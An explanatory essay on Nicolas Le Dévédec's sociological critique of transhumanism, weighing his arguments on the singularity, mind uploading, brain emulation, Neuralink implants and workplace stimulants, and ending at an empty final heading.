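# Nicolas Le Dévédec on the singularity, mind uploading and the merging of humans with AI

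## Le Dévédec's work and the visions he criticises

Nicolas Le Dévédec is a sociologist and political scientist who studies transhumanism, the movement to use technology to raise human physical, mental and emotional capacities far beyond their present limits. He is an associate professor at the business school HEC Montréal, according to its *Faculty list of Department of Management*. He has criticised the movement for more than a decade, mostly in French. His main complaint is political. He thinks the promise of better human beings draws attention away from the society they live in, whether or not anyone can keep that promise.

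Le Dévédec's work began with his doctoral thesis at the University of Rennes 1, *La société de l'amélioration* (2013), or "the society of improvement". Its subtitle refers to a reversal of human perfectibility, the Enlightenment idea that human beings can improve themselves and their condition without a fixed end point. The Montreal publisher Liber published the book in 2015. His 2018 article in English, *Unfit for the Future?*, takes its title from a 2012 book by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu and adds a question mark. They argued that human moral psychology is too primitive for the modern world and may need biomedical help.

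His second book on the subject, *Le mythe de l'humain augmenté* ("the myth of the enhanced human", 2021), extends the argument to the workplace and the ecological crisis. Dupont (2022), in *Nicolas Le Dévédec, Le mythe de l’humain augmenté*, quotes his warning about workers who must adapt biomedically and who absorb norms of performance ever more deeply. In 2025 Le Dévédec made the case in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and Stuff republished the English version. He mentions there that he has written three book-length essays on the movement, but does not give their titles. The argument discussed here appears in the books of 2015 and 2021.

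### From the extropians to Silicon Valley

Transhumanists want to use technology for human enhancement, in French *l'humain augmenté*, which means using drugs, genetics or devices to improve performance instead of treating illness. According to Institut Diderot's *L’avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), people have so far used technology on the outside world, and transhumanists would also use it on the human constitution. Enhancement taken to its furthest point would produce the posthuman, a future being with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "vastly greater capacities than present human beings have".

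Le Dévédec dates the movement to the United States of the early 1990s. The philosopher Max More founded its first official association, that of the extropians. Le Dévédec (2021) explains in *Sans limites* that More chose the name in opposition to entropy, the tendency of ordered systems to run down. The extropians refused to accept "natural" limits on lifespan or intelligence. They also foresaw no shortage of the resources needed for growth and expected life to spread from Earth into the cosmos. Le Dévédec gives the economic part of this creed as much weight as the biological part because he thinks More's beliefs in limitless human beings and limitless growth are inseparable.

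Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded a more academic body, the World Transhumanist Association, in 1998. It took the name Humanity+ in 2008, and *Le meilleur des mondes transhumanistes* (Le Dévédec, 2014) puts its membership at nearly 6,000. The technology industry gave the movement money and prestige. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil opened Singularity University in California in 2008. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier name Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel among the billionaires who promote human augmentation and the settlement of space.

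Bell and Taillandier start their history much earlier, in the 1920s, with the British scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal. Both were socialists who wanted to take control of human evolution and thought this required abolishing capitalism. The biologist Julian Huxley then popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, and liberal versions displaced the socialist ones during and after the Cold War. So the link between enhancement and capitalism, on which Le Dévédec insists, is a feature of the later movement, not of the idea itself. The two historians come close to him, however, in finding that most transhumanists look first to re-engineering human biology, and only then to better institutions, to make people flourish.

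### The singularity, uploading and the merger with AI

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that it transforms human life in unforeseeable ways. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in a 1993 essay, where he argued that machines more intelligent than humans would soon design still better ones. Kurzweil extrapolated from a trend in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to predict that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would occur in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

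Kurzweil argues that technical progress accelerates because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. Suppose each decade of the twenty-first century runs at the speed it reaches by its end. The first then holds 20 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of about 20,000 years over the century. Kurzweil grants that any single technology runs into limits, but he expects a new one to take over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. This is the weak point of the forecast, since the evidence that replacements will keep coming is that they have come before. He also expects humans to merge with their machines, and he sees the singularity as the culmination of that merger.

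Mind uploading is the proposed copying or transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known description in *Mind Children* (1988). In his scenario, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that reproduces its behaviour. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation and compare them. Once the two feel the same, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. If Moravec is right, the patient's mind is running on a computer by the time the skull is empty.

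That "if" depends on Moravec's philosophical premise that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the material carrying the pattern does not matter. Anyone who thinks a person is a living body will conclude that the patient died on the table and was replaced by a good imitation. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later wrote a more technical account, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), in which researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model and run it on hardware powerful enough for the model to behave essentially as the original did. They treated this as an engineering problem and largely set aside the question of personal identity.

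Musk proposes a more modest method, linking living brains to computers through implants. When he presented the work of his company Neuralink in 2019, he said the long-term goal was a kind of symbiosis with artificial intelligence. Behind this goal is a worry that machines will surpass unaided human brains, which therefore need an upgrade. In the Conversation essay, Le Dévédec summarises the purpose as making brains faster, more efficient and ultimately more competitive.

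He reads Moravec similarly. In the sentence he quotes in the essay, Moravec claims that humanity would almost certainly die out if the whole species agreed to reject progress, a claim that does not concern uploading. Le Dévédec is interested in the form of this reasoning, in which technical change is a given and the only open question is how humans will adjust to it.

### The reversal of perfectibility

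His starting thesis is about the origin of that form of reasoning. Transhumanists say they are heirs of the Enlightenment, and Bostrom lists Condorcet and Kant among the movement's forebears. Le Dévédec accepts part of this claim and disputes the rest.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau coined the word "perfectibility" in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). In Le Dévédec's reading, thinkers in the tradition that followed from Rousseau aimed to improve the conditions of social life as a whole. They tied the improvement of people to social justice and political liberty, and relied on education and democracy to bring both about. They sought to remedy ignorance and servility by changing the social arrangements that caused them.

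Rousseau's own texts fit this reading fairly well. He opened *The Social Contract* (1762) by proposing to take men as they are and laws as they might be, which is nearly the reverse of the transhumanist programme. Yet later in the book he wrote that whoever founds a people's institutions must feel able to change human nature. Like More and Moravec, he wanted to change human beings, but he expected laws and a shared civic life to do it. He was also ambivalent about progress, and in the *Discourse* he blamed perfectibility itself for much of human misery.

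In his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, written in hiding during the French Revolution, the Marquis de Condorcet hoped for equality between nations and within them. He had earlier drawn up a plan for public education. But the *Sketch* also predicted that medicine would lengthen human life with no limit that anyone could specify. Le Dévédec acknowledges this side of Condorcet. He places him with Francis Bacon and the physician Pierre Cabanis among those who wanted to perfect nature, including human nature, by technical means, and in *Sans limites* he grants that transhumanists have some right to claim them as forerunners.

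Le Dévédec claims that modern thought had both a social and a technical ambition and was never reduced to the technical one, whereas transhumanists keep the technical ambition and abandon the social one. He later called the social ambition autonomy and the technical one mastery, terms he took from the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis. Gènéthique's *Transhumanism refutes the possibility of an authentically human life* quotes his shortest version of the claim, that the Enlightenment set out to "change the world" and transhumanism to "change human beings".

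He calls the result depoliticisation, meaning that people come to treat a problem society could decide about as a technical or biological one. In his 2019 article *La grande adaptation*, he makes the same criticism of transhumanists who call for social progress, arguing that their biological and evolutionary explanations clear capitalist societies of responsibility. The Conversation essay gives two examples. Savulescu and Persson attribute violence to a moral sense inherited from early human history and see few good objections to improving it biomedically. Proponents of "human engineering" respond to climate change by considering drugs that would make people intolerant of meat, and genetic changes that would make them smaller and so less of a burden on the planet.

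The climate case supports Le Dévédec's charge only in part. The proposal comes from a 2012 paper by the philosophers Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache, who suggested that such changes could help ordinary behavioural and market measures to succeed. They meant human engineering to supplement those measures, but Le Dévédec writes as if they meant it to replace them. He could answer that taxes and changed shopping habits leave the growth economy intact, and that a society which makes its children smaller before it questions growth has strange priorities. But that argument does not show that someone who favours enhancement must give up on politics, and Haldane and Bernal plainly did not.

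### What he means by "myth"

The title of the 2021 book could mislead readers into expecting a debunking in which engineers explain why none of this will work. One example of such criticism is a contribution to CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme*, which dismisses uploading as the fantasy of a few megalomaniacs, arguing that biologists cannot yet say what makes one brain a particular self.

In the Conversation essay, Le Dévédec writes that the main danger is less that the promises will come true than that they will "blind and distract us" from changing how society works. Similarly, according to the publisher's description of *Le mythe de l'humain augmenté*, sensational talk of the future gets in the way of thinking about the science, economics and politics of enhancement. "Myth" is therefore best read as a story that people live by, whatever its technical merits. The story is that humans are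 a deficient species that must upgrade itself or disappear, and it makes the present economic order seem natural.

In *Sans limites*, a text reworked from a chapter of the book, he also calls the freedom and control that enhancement is supposed to bring "illusory", for reasons that concern politics and ecology more than engineering. He does not deny that enhancement is happening. In 2014 he was already describing practices meant to raise human performance as a sociological reality, and he gave this as a reason to take the movement seriously.

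His case still includes one empirical prediction. In *Sans limites* he argues that nobody can keep optimising body and mind without reaching the limits of both, and he cites burnout as evidence. A technology that really removed fatigue would count against that claim but not against his political objection, because the tireless worker would still have adapted to a pace that someone else had set.

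## Why he sees the singularity and mind uploading as a false freedom

In *Sans limites*, Le Dévédec argues that the freedom of the enhanced human is illusory. He starts from a distinction between two kinds of freedom, which he takes from Castoriadis, who thought that modern societies live by two ideals and often confuse them. One is autonomy, the capacity of people, individually and together, to set their own rules and limits. The other is what Castoriadis called the imaginary of mastery, the ideal of unlimited technical control over nature and human life. Le Dévédec connects autonomy with democracy, and mastery with capitalism and its endless growth.

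Le Dévédec borrows the word "deliverance" from the philosopher Aurélien Berlan to describe what mastery promises each person, which is release from natural and social necessities. People who want deliverance hope to leave the burden of meeting these necessities to someone or something else, while people who want autonomy take it on themselves, because only then can they decide what it consists of and where it ends. For example, a family that lives on delivered meals has deliverance with respect to food, while one that keeps a garden with its neighbours has more work but also some autonomy. Berlan also warns that the institutions that take over people's burdens end up imposing demands of their own, and most of Le Dévédec's argument develops from that warning.

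### Freedom from the body

Le Dévédec thinks transhumanists understand freedom entirely as deliverance, and so see whatever comes with being a living creature, including frailty, dependence and death, as an obstacle. He quotes the futurologist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who wrote in 1989 that the only limits are in some people's imaginations. He also quotes Marc Roux, of the French transhumanist association, who hopes for "amortality", a life without most diseases or ageing that might last for centuries.

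"Entirely" is too strong, because Roux is a technoprogressive, a transhumanist who wants enhancement combined with social reform and fair access, and such reform requires politics. Le Dévédec answers that even this wing of the movement never seriously questions growth or mastery. His best evidence is the end of a book by Roux and Didier Coeurnelle, where they say they want people to be able to say one day that humanity's future has no known limit.

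Le Dévédec concedes that transhumanists inherited this ideal from the Enlightenment, which also sought mastery. He used to emphasize their break with it. *La société de l'amélioration* described a reversal of perfectibility, and in 2014 he wrote that transhumanists depart decisively from the Enlightenment. The two positions are consistent, because in 2014 he already counted technical ambition as part of the modern project. But the later position leaves him more to prove. He can no longer simply appeal to the Enlightenment against transhumanists, and has to show that the half of it they are carrying on fails.

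Le Dévédec argues that people who pursue mastery end up with less control over their lives. He does not rely on the bioconservative argument that enhancement violates human nature, human dignity or the sanctity of life, because he thinks there is no fixed human nature to violate.

### Where the limits go

Le Dévédec thinks technology shifts natural limits rather than abolishing them. A "technical macrosystem" takes over whatever the body or the community used to handle, and people come to depend on this system but have little political control over it. Here he follows earlier French critics of technology, including Jacques Ellul and Alain Gras.

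In *Corps augmentés, êtres exploités*, Le Dévédec (2017) gives the example of Facebook, Google and Apple, which offered employees health insurance that paid for freezing their eggs. Egg freezing makes the age at which fertility declines matter less to a woman's career. But she then relies on a clinic, an insurer and an employer, and the employer may treat her new freedom as a reason to expect uninterrupted work. Le Dévédec quotes Anne Weisberg of the Families and Work Institute, who thought that staff in companies where everyone works all the time would take the offer to mean that they should do the same. He concludes that people who count on technology to free them are leaving their liberation to private firms.

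He overlooks that the woman has a choice she lacked before. Her employer's power undermines that choice, but a union or a law could reduce that power without restricting egg freezing.

Le Dévédec finally argues that limits come back in a worse form when people deny them. Castoriadis called modern control a "pseudo-mastery". The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, another of Le Dévédec's sources, writes that the world seems to withdraw and become threatening just as people make it available to themselves. Climate change fits this description well. Fossil fuels spared many people much of the labour and cold their ancestors endured, but the carbon dioxide is now changing the conditions in which people live.

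His other examples are less convincing. He blames the coronavirus pandemic on the capitalist way of inhabiting the world, but epidemics are much older than capitalism. He also coins the phrase "pathologies of enhancement" for the exhaustion of people who are always optimising themselves. The idea is plausible, though he gives no figures to separate the effects of enhancement from those of overwork.

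### A person on a server

Le Dévédec does not discuss the singularity or uploading at length in either *Sans limites* or his 2025 essay, which Stuff republished as *Improving human beings to make them perform*. In the 2014 article he lists the fusion of humans and machines, along with cryonics and "liberal eugenics", among the ways transhumanists hope to reach posthumanity. He introduces Kurzweil there as a successful author, an adviser to the US army and a recent Google recruit. He treats Kurzweil's standing as a reason to take the movement seriously but does not discuss his forecasts. He comes closest to uploading in the 2025 essay, where he describes the movement's final goal as a stage of evolution in which people live forever, free of biological determinism.

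Uploading is the purest version of that goal, so his argument ought to apply to it, though he does not draw that inference himself. Suppose that Moravec's robot surgeon succeeds and the patient wakes up inside a computer. The patient no longer gets hungry or old, which is deliverance in Berlan's sense, but now needs electricity, cooling, working chips, technicians to replace the chips when they fail, and space in a building that someone owns. A living body is fragile, but it repairs itself to some extent and can move elsewhere. An uploaded person can leave only if another operator agrees to run the file. Whoever controls the machine can also slow, pause, copy or edit the program, perhaps without the person noticing.

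In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson analyzed an economy of uploaded people. He expected employers to copy the best workers until competition drove wages down to roughly the cost of running them. This resembles Le Dévédec's picture of the enhanced worker, and the resemblance is more striking because Hanson is not an anti-capitalist.

Uploaded minds would still face ecological limits, because servers use energy and minerals, but they might not get exhausted, because an operator could restart a tired mind from a rested copy. For Le Dévédec, losing that limit would be worse than keeping it, since fatigue is one of the few things that now stops an employer from asking for more.

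One objection to Le Dévédec's argument is that uploaded people could own their servers in common and adopt a constitution with a right to electricity and a ban on copying anyone without consent. They would then be autonomous by Castoriadis's definition. So the argument shows that uploading would not bring autonomy by itself, and that an uploaded person without political power would be unusually helpless. It rules out autonomy altogether only if large technical systems always escape political control. Le Dévédec supports that claim mainly by citing other critics of technology. But many cities run their own water supply under elected councils, some of them quite well.

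### Whether anyone could be uploaded

Many neuroscientists object more simply that nobody knows how to upload a mind. In *Is Transhumanism a Sham?*, Danièle Tritsch and Jean Mariani argue that the greatest obstacle is limited knowledge of biology, more than the state of AI. They think scientists would have to fully understand how the brain works before they could move a mind into a machine. They share some of Le Dévédec's politics and complain of an "economics of promises", the notion that enough money will buy eternal youth. But a successful upload would refute their main argument without affecting his.

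Nobody knows which parts of a brain must be reproduced to copy it. Supporters of brain emulation still hope to copy one by reproducing its parts without understanding the whole, as people can copy a text in a language they cannot read.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call this a central unresolved question. They distinguish a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. The model would probably make one up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

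The field is still far from meeting this standard, even for small animals. No method can yet record the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers have mapped several complete connectomes, or wiring diagrams, of adult fruit flies, but they cannot yet work out from the wiring alone how the neurons behave. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at that price would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

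The mapping also destroys the brain. Moravec imagined a conscious patient, but today's technicians fix the brain chemically after death, remove it and cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, with simplified biology, on large clusters of graphics processors. If uploads needed equipment like that, large companies or states would probably own the machines they ran on. The survey does not address consciousness or whether a person's personality would survive.

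Work on flies went further in 2026. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), researchers built a fly's connectome into the program that controlled a simulated body. By October, another group had obtained some behaviour from a connectome without training it (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). A November study, *The cyborg fly* (2026), found that reflexes still worked with engineered actuators but that coordination needed stand-ins. Earlier that year, The Verge had run an article headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer", which *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites.

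The fly has roughly 140,000 neurons, and the mouse brain has about 70 million. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), researchers judge a coarse model of the mouse brain feasible within five years and a primate model in ten. Even if the researchers are right, a general model of a primate brain is a long way from a copy of one particular person.

Still, Tritsch and Mariani separate progress in AI too sharply from progress in biology. AI already does much of the tracing of neurons in microscope images, and the group behind the October fly study used Anthropic's Claude models to write some of its code. Advances in AI could shorten the timetable for uploading, which is a reason to want an objection that holds even if uploading is possible.

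### Dependence that adds to autonomy

Disabled people's experience challenges Le Dévédec's claim that depending on technology takes away people's autonomy. *L'humain augmenté*, from France's medical research institute Inserm, describes how a computer can decode brain activity and turn it into commands, and mentions the first patient with a Neuralink implant, who is quadriplegic. Someone who cannot move their hands but can now write a letter without waiting for a carer has more control over their own life, even though they depend on one more machine.

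He could set such cases aside as treatment rather than enhancement, but that would not help much. His argument about the transfer of limits applies to any device that takes over a bodily function, including a ventilator as much as an uploaded mind.

The dependence is real, though. In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that Second Sight had stopped making its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 blind people with a device in their eye that nobody supported. These patients had gained some vision, but they lacked a guarantee of repairs or any say in whether they would keep that vision, and giving up technology would have provided neither.

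Le Dévédec could make a better version of his claim by building on his quotation from the sociologist Céline Lafontaine, who writes that autonomy is possible only when people recognise the dependence on which their existence rests. On that view, everyone depends on something, and a technology should be judged by whether the people who rely on it can influence how others run it. A wheelchair that its user can have repaired at any workshop does well on that test, while uploading does badly as long as someone else owns the servers.

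The disability objection does not lend much support to uploading either, because people can want a better arm without wanting to leave their bodies. In Medical Health Humanities' *Therapy or enhancement* (2025), a critic of transhumanist fiction objects that writers who treat the body as worthless land ignore what embodiment means to disabled people. The roboticist Nathanaël Jarrassé writes in *The Myth of Human Enhancement* (2017) that prostheses do not turn their wearers into man-machines.

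### The singularity as a hope and as a forecast

The philosopher François Kammerer makes a complaint in *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique* (2013) that applies to much of Le Dévédec's work. He writes that until recently, most philosophers who discussed the singularity, especially in French, treated it as a type of prophecy and asked what it was a symptom of. Few asked whether the prediction was true.

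Kammerer starts from the idea that intelligent machines would design still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this before Vinge, and the philosopher David Chalmers later developed it. Kammerer goes much further than Good. He argues that an atheist who believes only in the material universe should take seriously the possibility that a godlike being will one day exist, able to resurrect the dead and make them immortal. He considers this too probable to ignore, though he does not call it likely.

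He assumes that AI will keep improving, that it does not matter what a mind is made of (Moravec also held this), and that a person survives if their psychology does. A materialist can reject the last two assumptions.

Castoriadis used "heteronomy", the opposite of autonomy, for the condition of societies that believe their laws come from outside, for instance from gods. In Kammerer's forecast, a being would hand out salvation and reward or punish the resurrected differently. Le Dévédec could accept the whole forecast and still object to living under such a ruler.

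Good expressed the hope in terms that fit Berlan's definition of deliverance almost perfectly. In his 1965 paper, he called the first machine more intelligent than any human "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People would therefore rely on the machine even for the means of controlling it. But someone can believe in the singularity without welcoming it. Vinge subtitled his 1993 essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era" and counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. The charge of false freedom applies to Kurzweil, who looks forward to the merger, but hardly to Vinge.

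Whether AI speeds up AI research is a factual question, and a person can believe it does without wanting to be freed from anything. Kammerer takes a second argument, about speed, from Chalmers. Computing speed has tended to double with every two years of human work. If faster machines take over the design work, each doubling should take less time than the one before. The argument fails if the doublings stop or if people remain the slow part of the process.

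In the 2025 essay, Le Dévédec puts the "progress" of AI in quotation marks and notes that transhumanists consider it inevitable. Even a real acceleration would not prove it inevitable, since people would still be choosing to hand AI research over to machines. But it would be a reason not to treat the singularity only as a distraction, because if machines take over most AI research, societies may have much less time to set the rules and limits he wants. How likely this is depends on what the machines can do, which an analysis of transhumanist ideals cannot establish.

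## Neuralink and the claim that humans must keep up with AI

Le Dévédec discusses AI most directly in his 2025 essay, as one of several examples of the same reasoning. In the version that Stuff republished, he writes that transhumanists believe AI will keep advancing whatever people decide, that the human brain is biologically obsolete by comparison, and that a species that falls behind has no future. He says they conclude that people must upgrade their brains.

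This reasoning rests on a low opinion of the human body, which Le Dévédec traces to the start of the movement. In an open letter to Mother Nature, Max More called what she had made "glorious, yet deeply flawed". Roux and Coeurnelle think it would be arrogant to call humans perfect, but hardly anyone does, and human imperfection need not be the cause of the problem.

Le Dévédec replies that transhumanists blame human biology for pressures that society has created. A brain can be obsolete only for a particular task at the speed someone expects. For example, an accountant who needs a morning to check the books is quick enough until her firm buys software and wants the result by ten o'clock. She is now too slow only because her employer has changed the job. If she takes a stimulant or, one day, gets an implant to keep up, she solves the firm's problem with her own body and nobody discusses whether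 the deadline is sensible, which is what Le Dévédec means by depoliticisation.

The reply is strong when an identifiable person sets the pace, but weaker when rivals set it for each other. If a competitor's staff already work at machine speed, the employer may have as little choice as the accountant. Le Dévédec would rightly say that competition is also a social arrangement, but changing it requires agreement among rivals, which is much harder than criticising a boss.

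### The same diagnosis for violence and climate change

Le Dévédec finds the same reasoning in moral enhancement and in human engineering for climate change, which both treat a social problem as an inherited defect. The essay also mentions making bodies more resistant to extreme temperatures, which supports his argument better than the drug against meat-eating does. Eating less meat at least cuts emissions, whereas people who can tolerate the heat have one less reason to stop the warming.

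Persson and Savulescu have an answer that Le Dévédec does not consider in the essay. In *Unfit for the Future* they argued that liberal democracies handle climate change badly because voters care most about themselves, the people close to them and the near future. If so, the political change he wants depends on voters whose minds Persson and Savulescu think are inadequate. He could reply that the same voters would also have to approve moral enhancement and choose who administers it, and that if they are wise enough for that, they may also be wise enough to approve a carbon tax.

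### Spectacle and distraction

Le Dévédec writes that his books invite readers to step back from "spectacle transhumanism". He does not define the phrase in the essay, but he uses it after complaining of sensational claims and Silicon Valley hype. His example of such a claim comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said in 2017 that in two or three centuries the beings who dominate the Earth will differ from us far more than we differ from Neanderthals or chimpanzees. Harari is not a transhumanist and often presents such futures as a warning, so the phrase seems to cover predictions by people who dread a posthuman future as well as by those who promote it.

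This helps to explain why he fears distraction more than the fulfilment of transhumanist promises. Thomas (2024), in *Transhumanism*, similarly complained that a technology elite's grand story of upgrading humanity draws attention away from present injustices. The claim rests partly on the empirical assumption that people who think about enhancement think less about reform. Le Dévédec offers no evidence for this in the essay, and an experiment on a related question suggests the opposite. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk and colleagues told some of their more than 650 participants about spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to counter global warming. Those participants then did more to offset carbon emissions than the others, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. However, the experiment provides little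 evidence about governments and investors, and Le Dévédec has more reason to worry about where they put their money.

The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter (2025), in *Vers la deconstruction du transhumanisme*, considers the movement a more immediate danger. He writes that transhumanism is now in power, and names Musk. He says opposing it may be even more urgent than the climate crisis, because transhumanists want either to rebuild the planet as a machine or to leave it. Le Dévédec introduces Musk as President Trump's "government efficiency" czar but draws no conclusion from the title. If people with these ambitions hold office, they can do harm even when the public is paying attention.

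### Musk's case for the implant

Musk's argument for Neuralink is more about survival than competition. According to *L'Homme augmenté*, a Futuribles review of a book by the psychiatrist Raphaël Gaillard, Musk argues that linking brains to machines is the only way to avoid being dominated by them. In *Do You Want to Be a Cyborg?*, a 2017 Project Syndicate commentary, Peter Singer and Agata Sagan write that Musk sees the alternative as elimination by our own superintelligent inventions. Le Dévédec leaves this fear out of his summary of Musk's purpose, which matters because a shorter working week might protect people from overwork but not from a hostile machine.

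Musk says people need an implant to increase bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between a person and a computer each second. People take in a lot through their eyes but reply slowly with their fingers, and he wants to remove that bottleneck. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister doubt that fingers are the bottleneck. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They predicted that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about that rate, and suggested that he could just use a telephone. If they are right, a faster connection will not help much, because people can't think fast enough to use it.

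### What the implants do so far

Neuralink's results are medical. The company makes a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by recording or stimulating brain activity. A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot inserts fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Software then identifies the movement the person intends and turns it into a command.

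Reuters reported that Neuralink had 12 people with implants in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026. By November it counted more than 30 and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to begin a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek approval for sale. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them, may be eligible. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant is still experimental and does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

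Neuralink's implant is still remarkable. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes people with quadriplegia controlling computers, smartphones and robotic limbs. The blog Live in the Future, citing Neuralink's own two-year report, gives a speed of 40 words per minute for turning thought into text. Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* reports that, in a separate trial, an implant turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice the patient had before falling ill.

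The hardware has been less reliable. Threads pulled out of the brain of the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, leaving about 150 working electrodes. Engineers improved the decoding software until he performed better than he had before the threads came out. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports on the second patient's device in 2024, when Musk was predicting that implants would soon beat the speed record by orders of magnitude. Nobody yet knows how long the threads will last, because the oldest implant, Arbaugh's, is less than three years old.

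Forty words a minute is a great gain for someone who cannot use their hands, but many office workers type faster. None of these results shows that an implant can make a healthy person think faster or keep up with AI. The device Vance describes in *The Merge* reads signals from Arbaugh's motor cortex, giving him a new way to operate a computer. Arbaugh still looks at the screen for the reply, although Vance writes of him having AI fused into his brain.

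Gaillard sees a continuum between repairing a brain and augmenting one, though he expects only narrow improvements in healthy people. The neurosurgeon Philippe Menei is more worried about commercialization. Musk has spoken of an implant that people could have put in and taken out at will, perhaps as a video game accessory, and Menei objects to this leap from solving medical problems to selling a consumer product. Le Dévédec's criticism applies much better to that product than to the current trials.

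### Stimulants at work

Neuralink's trials are for people with serious medical conditions, so Le Dévédec has to look elsewhere for evidence of how enhancement affects workers. *The Biopolitical Embodiment of Work in the Era of Human Enhancement* (*Body & Society*, 2020) examines the non-medical use of psychostimulants, drugs that increase alertness. Le Dévédec argues that people who use them to extend their limits take the demands of work into their own bodies. He calls this a form of biopower (Michel Foucault's term for power over people as living beings) in which individuals adjust their own biological norms, and he thinks it results in more intense work and more self-discipline.

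He describes the article as critical and exploratory. The sources in his 2017 article on the same theme give an idea of how he supports such claims. He cites a 2012 report from the UK's Academy of Medical Sciences on how enhancement might raise productivity, or allow people to work in harsher conditions and later in life. According to the report, brain stimulation could also interest employees who find parts of their job dull. He also cites a Belgian company that offered staff a microchip under the skin in place of an access card, which is intrusive but does not make anyone work faster.

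His best support comes from Karen Dale and Brian Bloomfield of Lancaster University, who argue that enhancement makes extreme work normal. In *Fit for work*, they give the example of doctors exhausted by overwork, for whom the proposed remedy is a drug instead of more medical staff. This shows depoliticisation more clearly than anything about Neuralink does, because the alternative is obvious and some hospital or ministry has decided not to pay for it.

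These sources describe what experts have imagined and what a few employers have tried, but not how many workers take stimulants, whether their employers encourage it or whether they end up working longer. Le Dévédec wrote in 2017 that such use was already common among students and in some professions, but he gave no figure. In a 2015 report, the German health insurer DAK found that 6.7 per cent of employees had at some time taken prescription drugs without medical need to improve their performance or mood, so many people had done it, but it was far from the norm.

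It is also unclear whether the drugs work. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave stimulants to 40 healthy volunteers before they tried hard puzzles. The volunteers put in more effort on the drugs, but the quality of that effort fell. This fits Le Dévédec's picture of workers who wear themselves out to meet a norm, though it also suggests employers would gain less from enhancement than he fears.

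### Reform and enhancement together

Technoprogressives' plans for social reform count against the claim that transhumanists have renounced politics. Le Dévédec answers that technoprogressives never seriously question growth, though he admits in *Sans limites* that not all transhumanists now share More's faith in unlimited resources. To show that they still want to control nature, he quotes the French technoprogressives' ecological manifesto, which opens with the remark that *Homo sapiens* has probably always dreamed of "mastering" nature.

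This answer changes the charge, because it shows that technoprogressives have politics Le Dévédec rejects, not that they have renounced politics. Most social democrats also want reform within a growing economy, and nobody accuses them of renouncing politics. Accepting growth is a serious fault if one supports degrowth, as he does, and believes that rich societies must produce and consume less. It will not trouble a reader who thinks growth can continue without ruining the planet.

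Arbaugh's life shows a different problem with the argument. A swimming accident in 2016 left him paralysed from the neck down, and before the implant he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. His family was not well off, and caring for him made it harder to get by. "I just draw in resources", he told Vance, "and give nothing out." Le Dévédec could fairly ask why a paralysed man should think of himself as a burden, and why his family had so little help. Better public support would have helped them, but it would not have let him move a chess piece on a screen by himself, so he had good reason to want the implant as well.

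Le Dévédec can welcome that implant without contradiction, because he objects to the demand that healthy people keep up with AI. But the choice he offers at the end of the essay, between changing political course and using technology to adapt to a damaged world, is too simple. The contraceptive pill changed women's bodies, and many women who took it also campaigned to change the law and the workplace.

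A narrower version of his claim is easier to defend. Enhancement hinders reform when it spares people from making changes they would otherwise have to make. For example, a hospital that can keep its doctors awake with drugs has less reason to hire more doctors. The implant that lets Arbaugh play chess doesn't relieve anyone of a similar obligation, unless a government uses it as an excuse to cut his care.

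### Who sets the pace of AI

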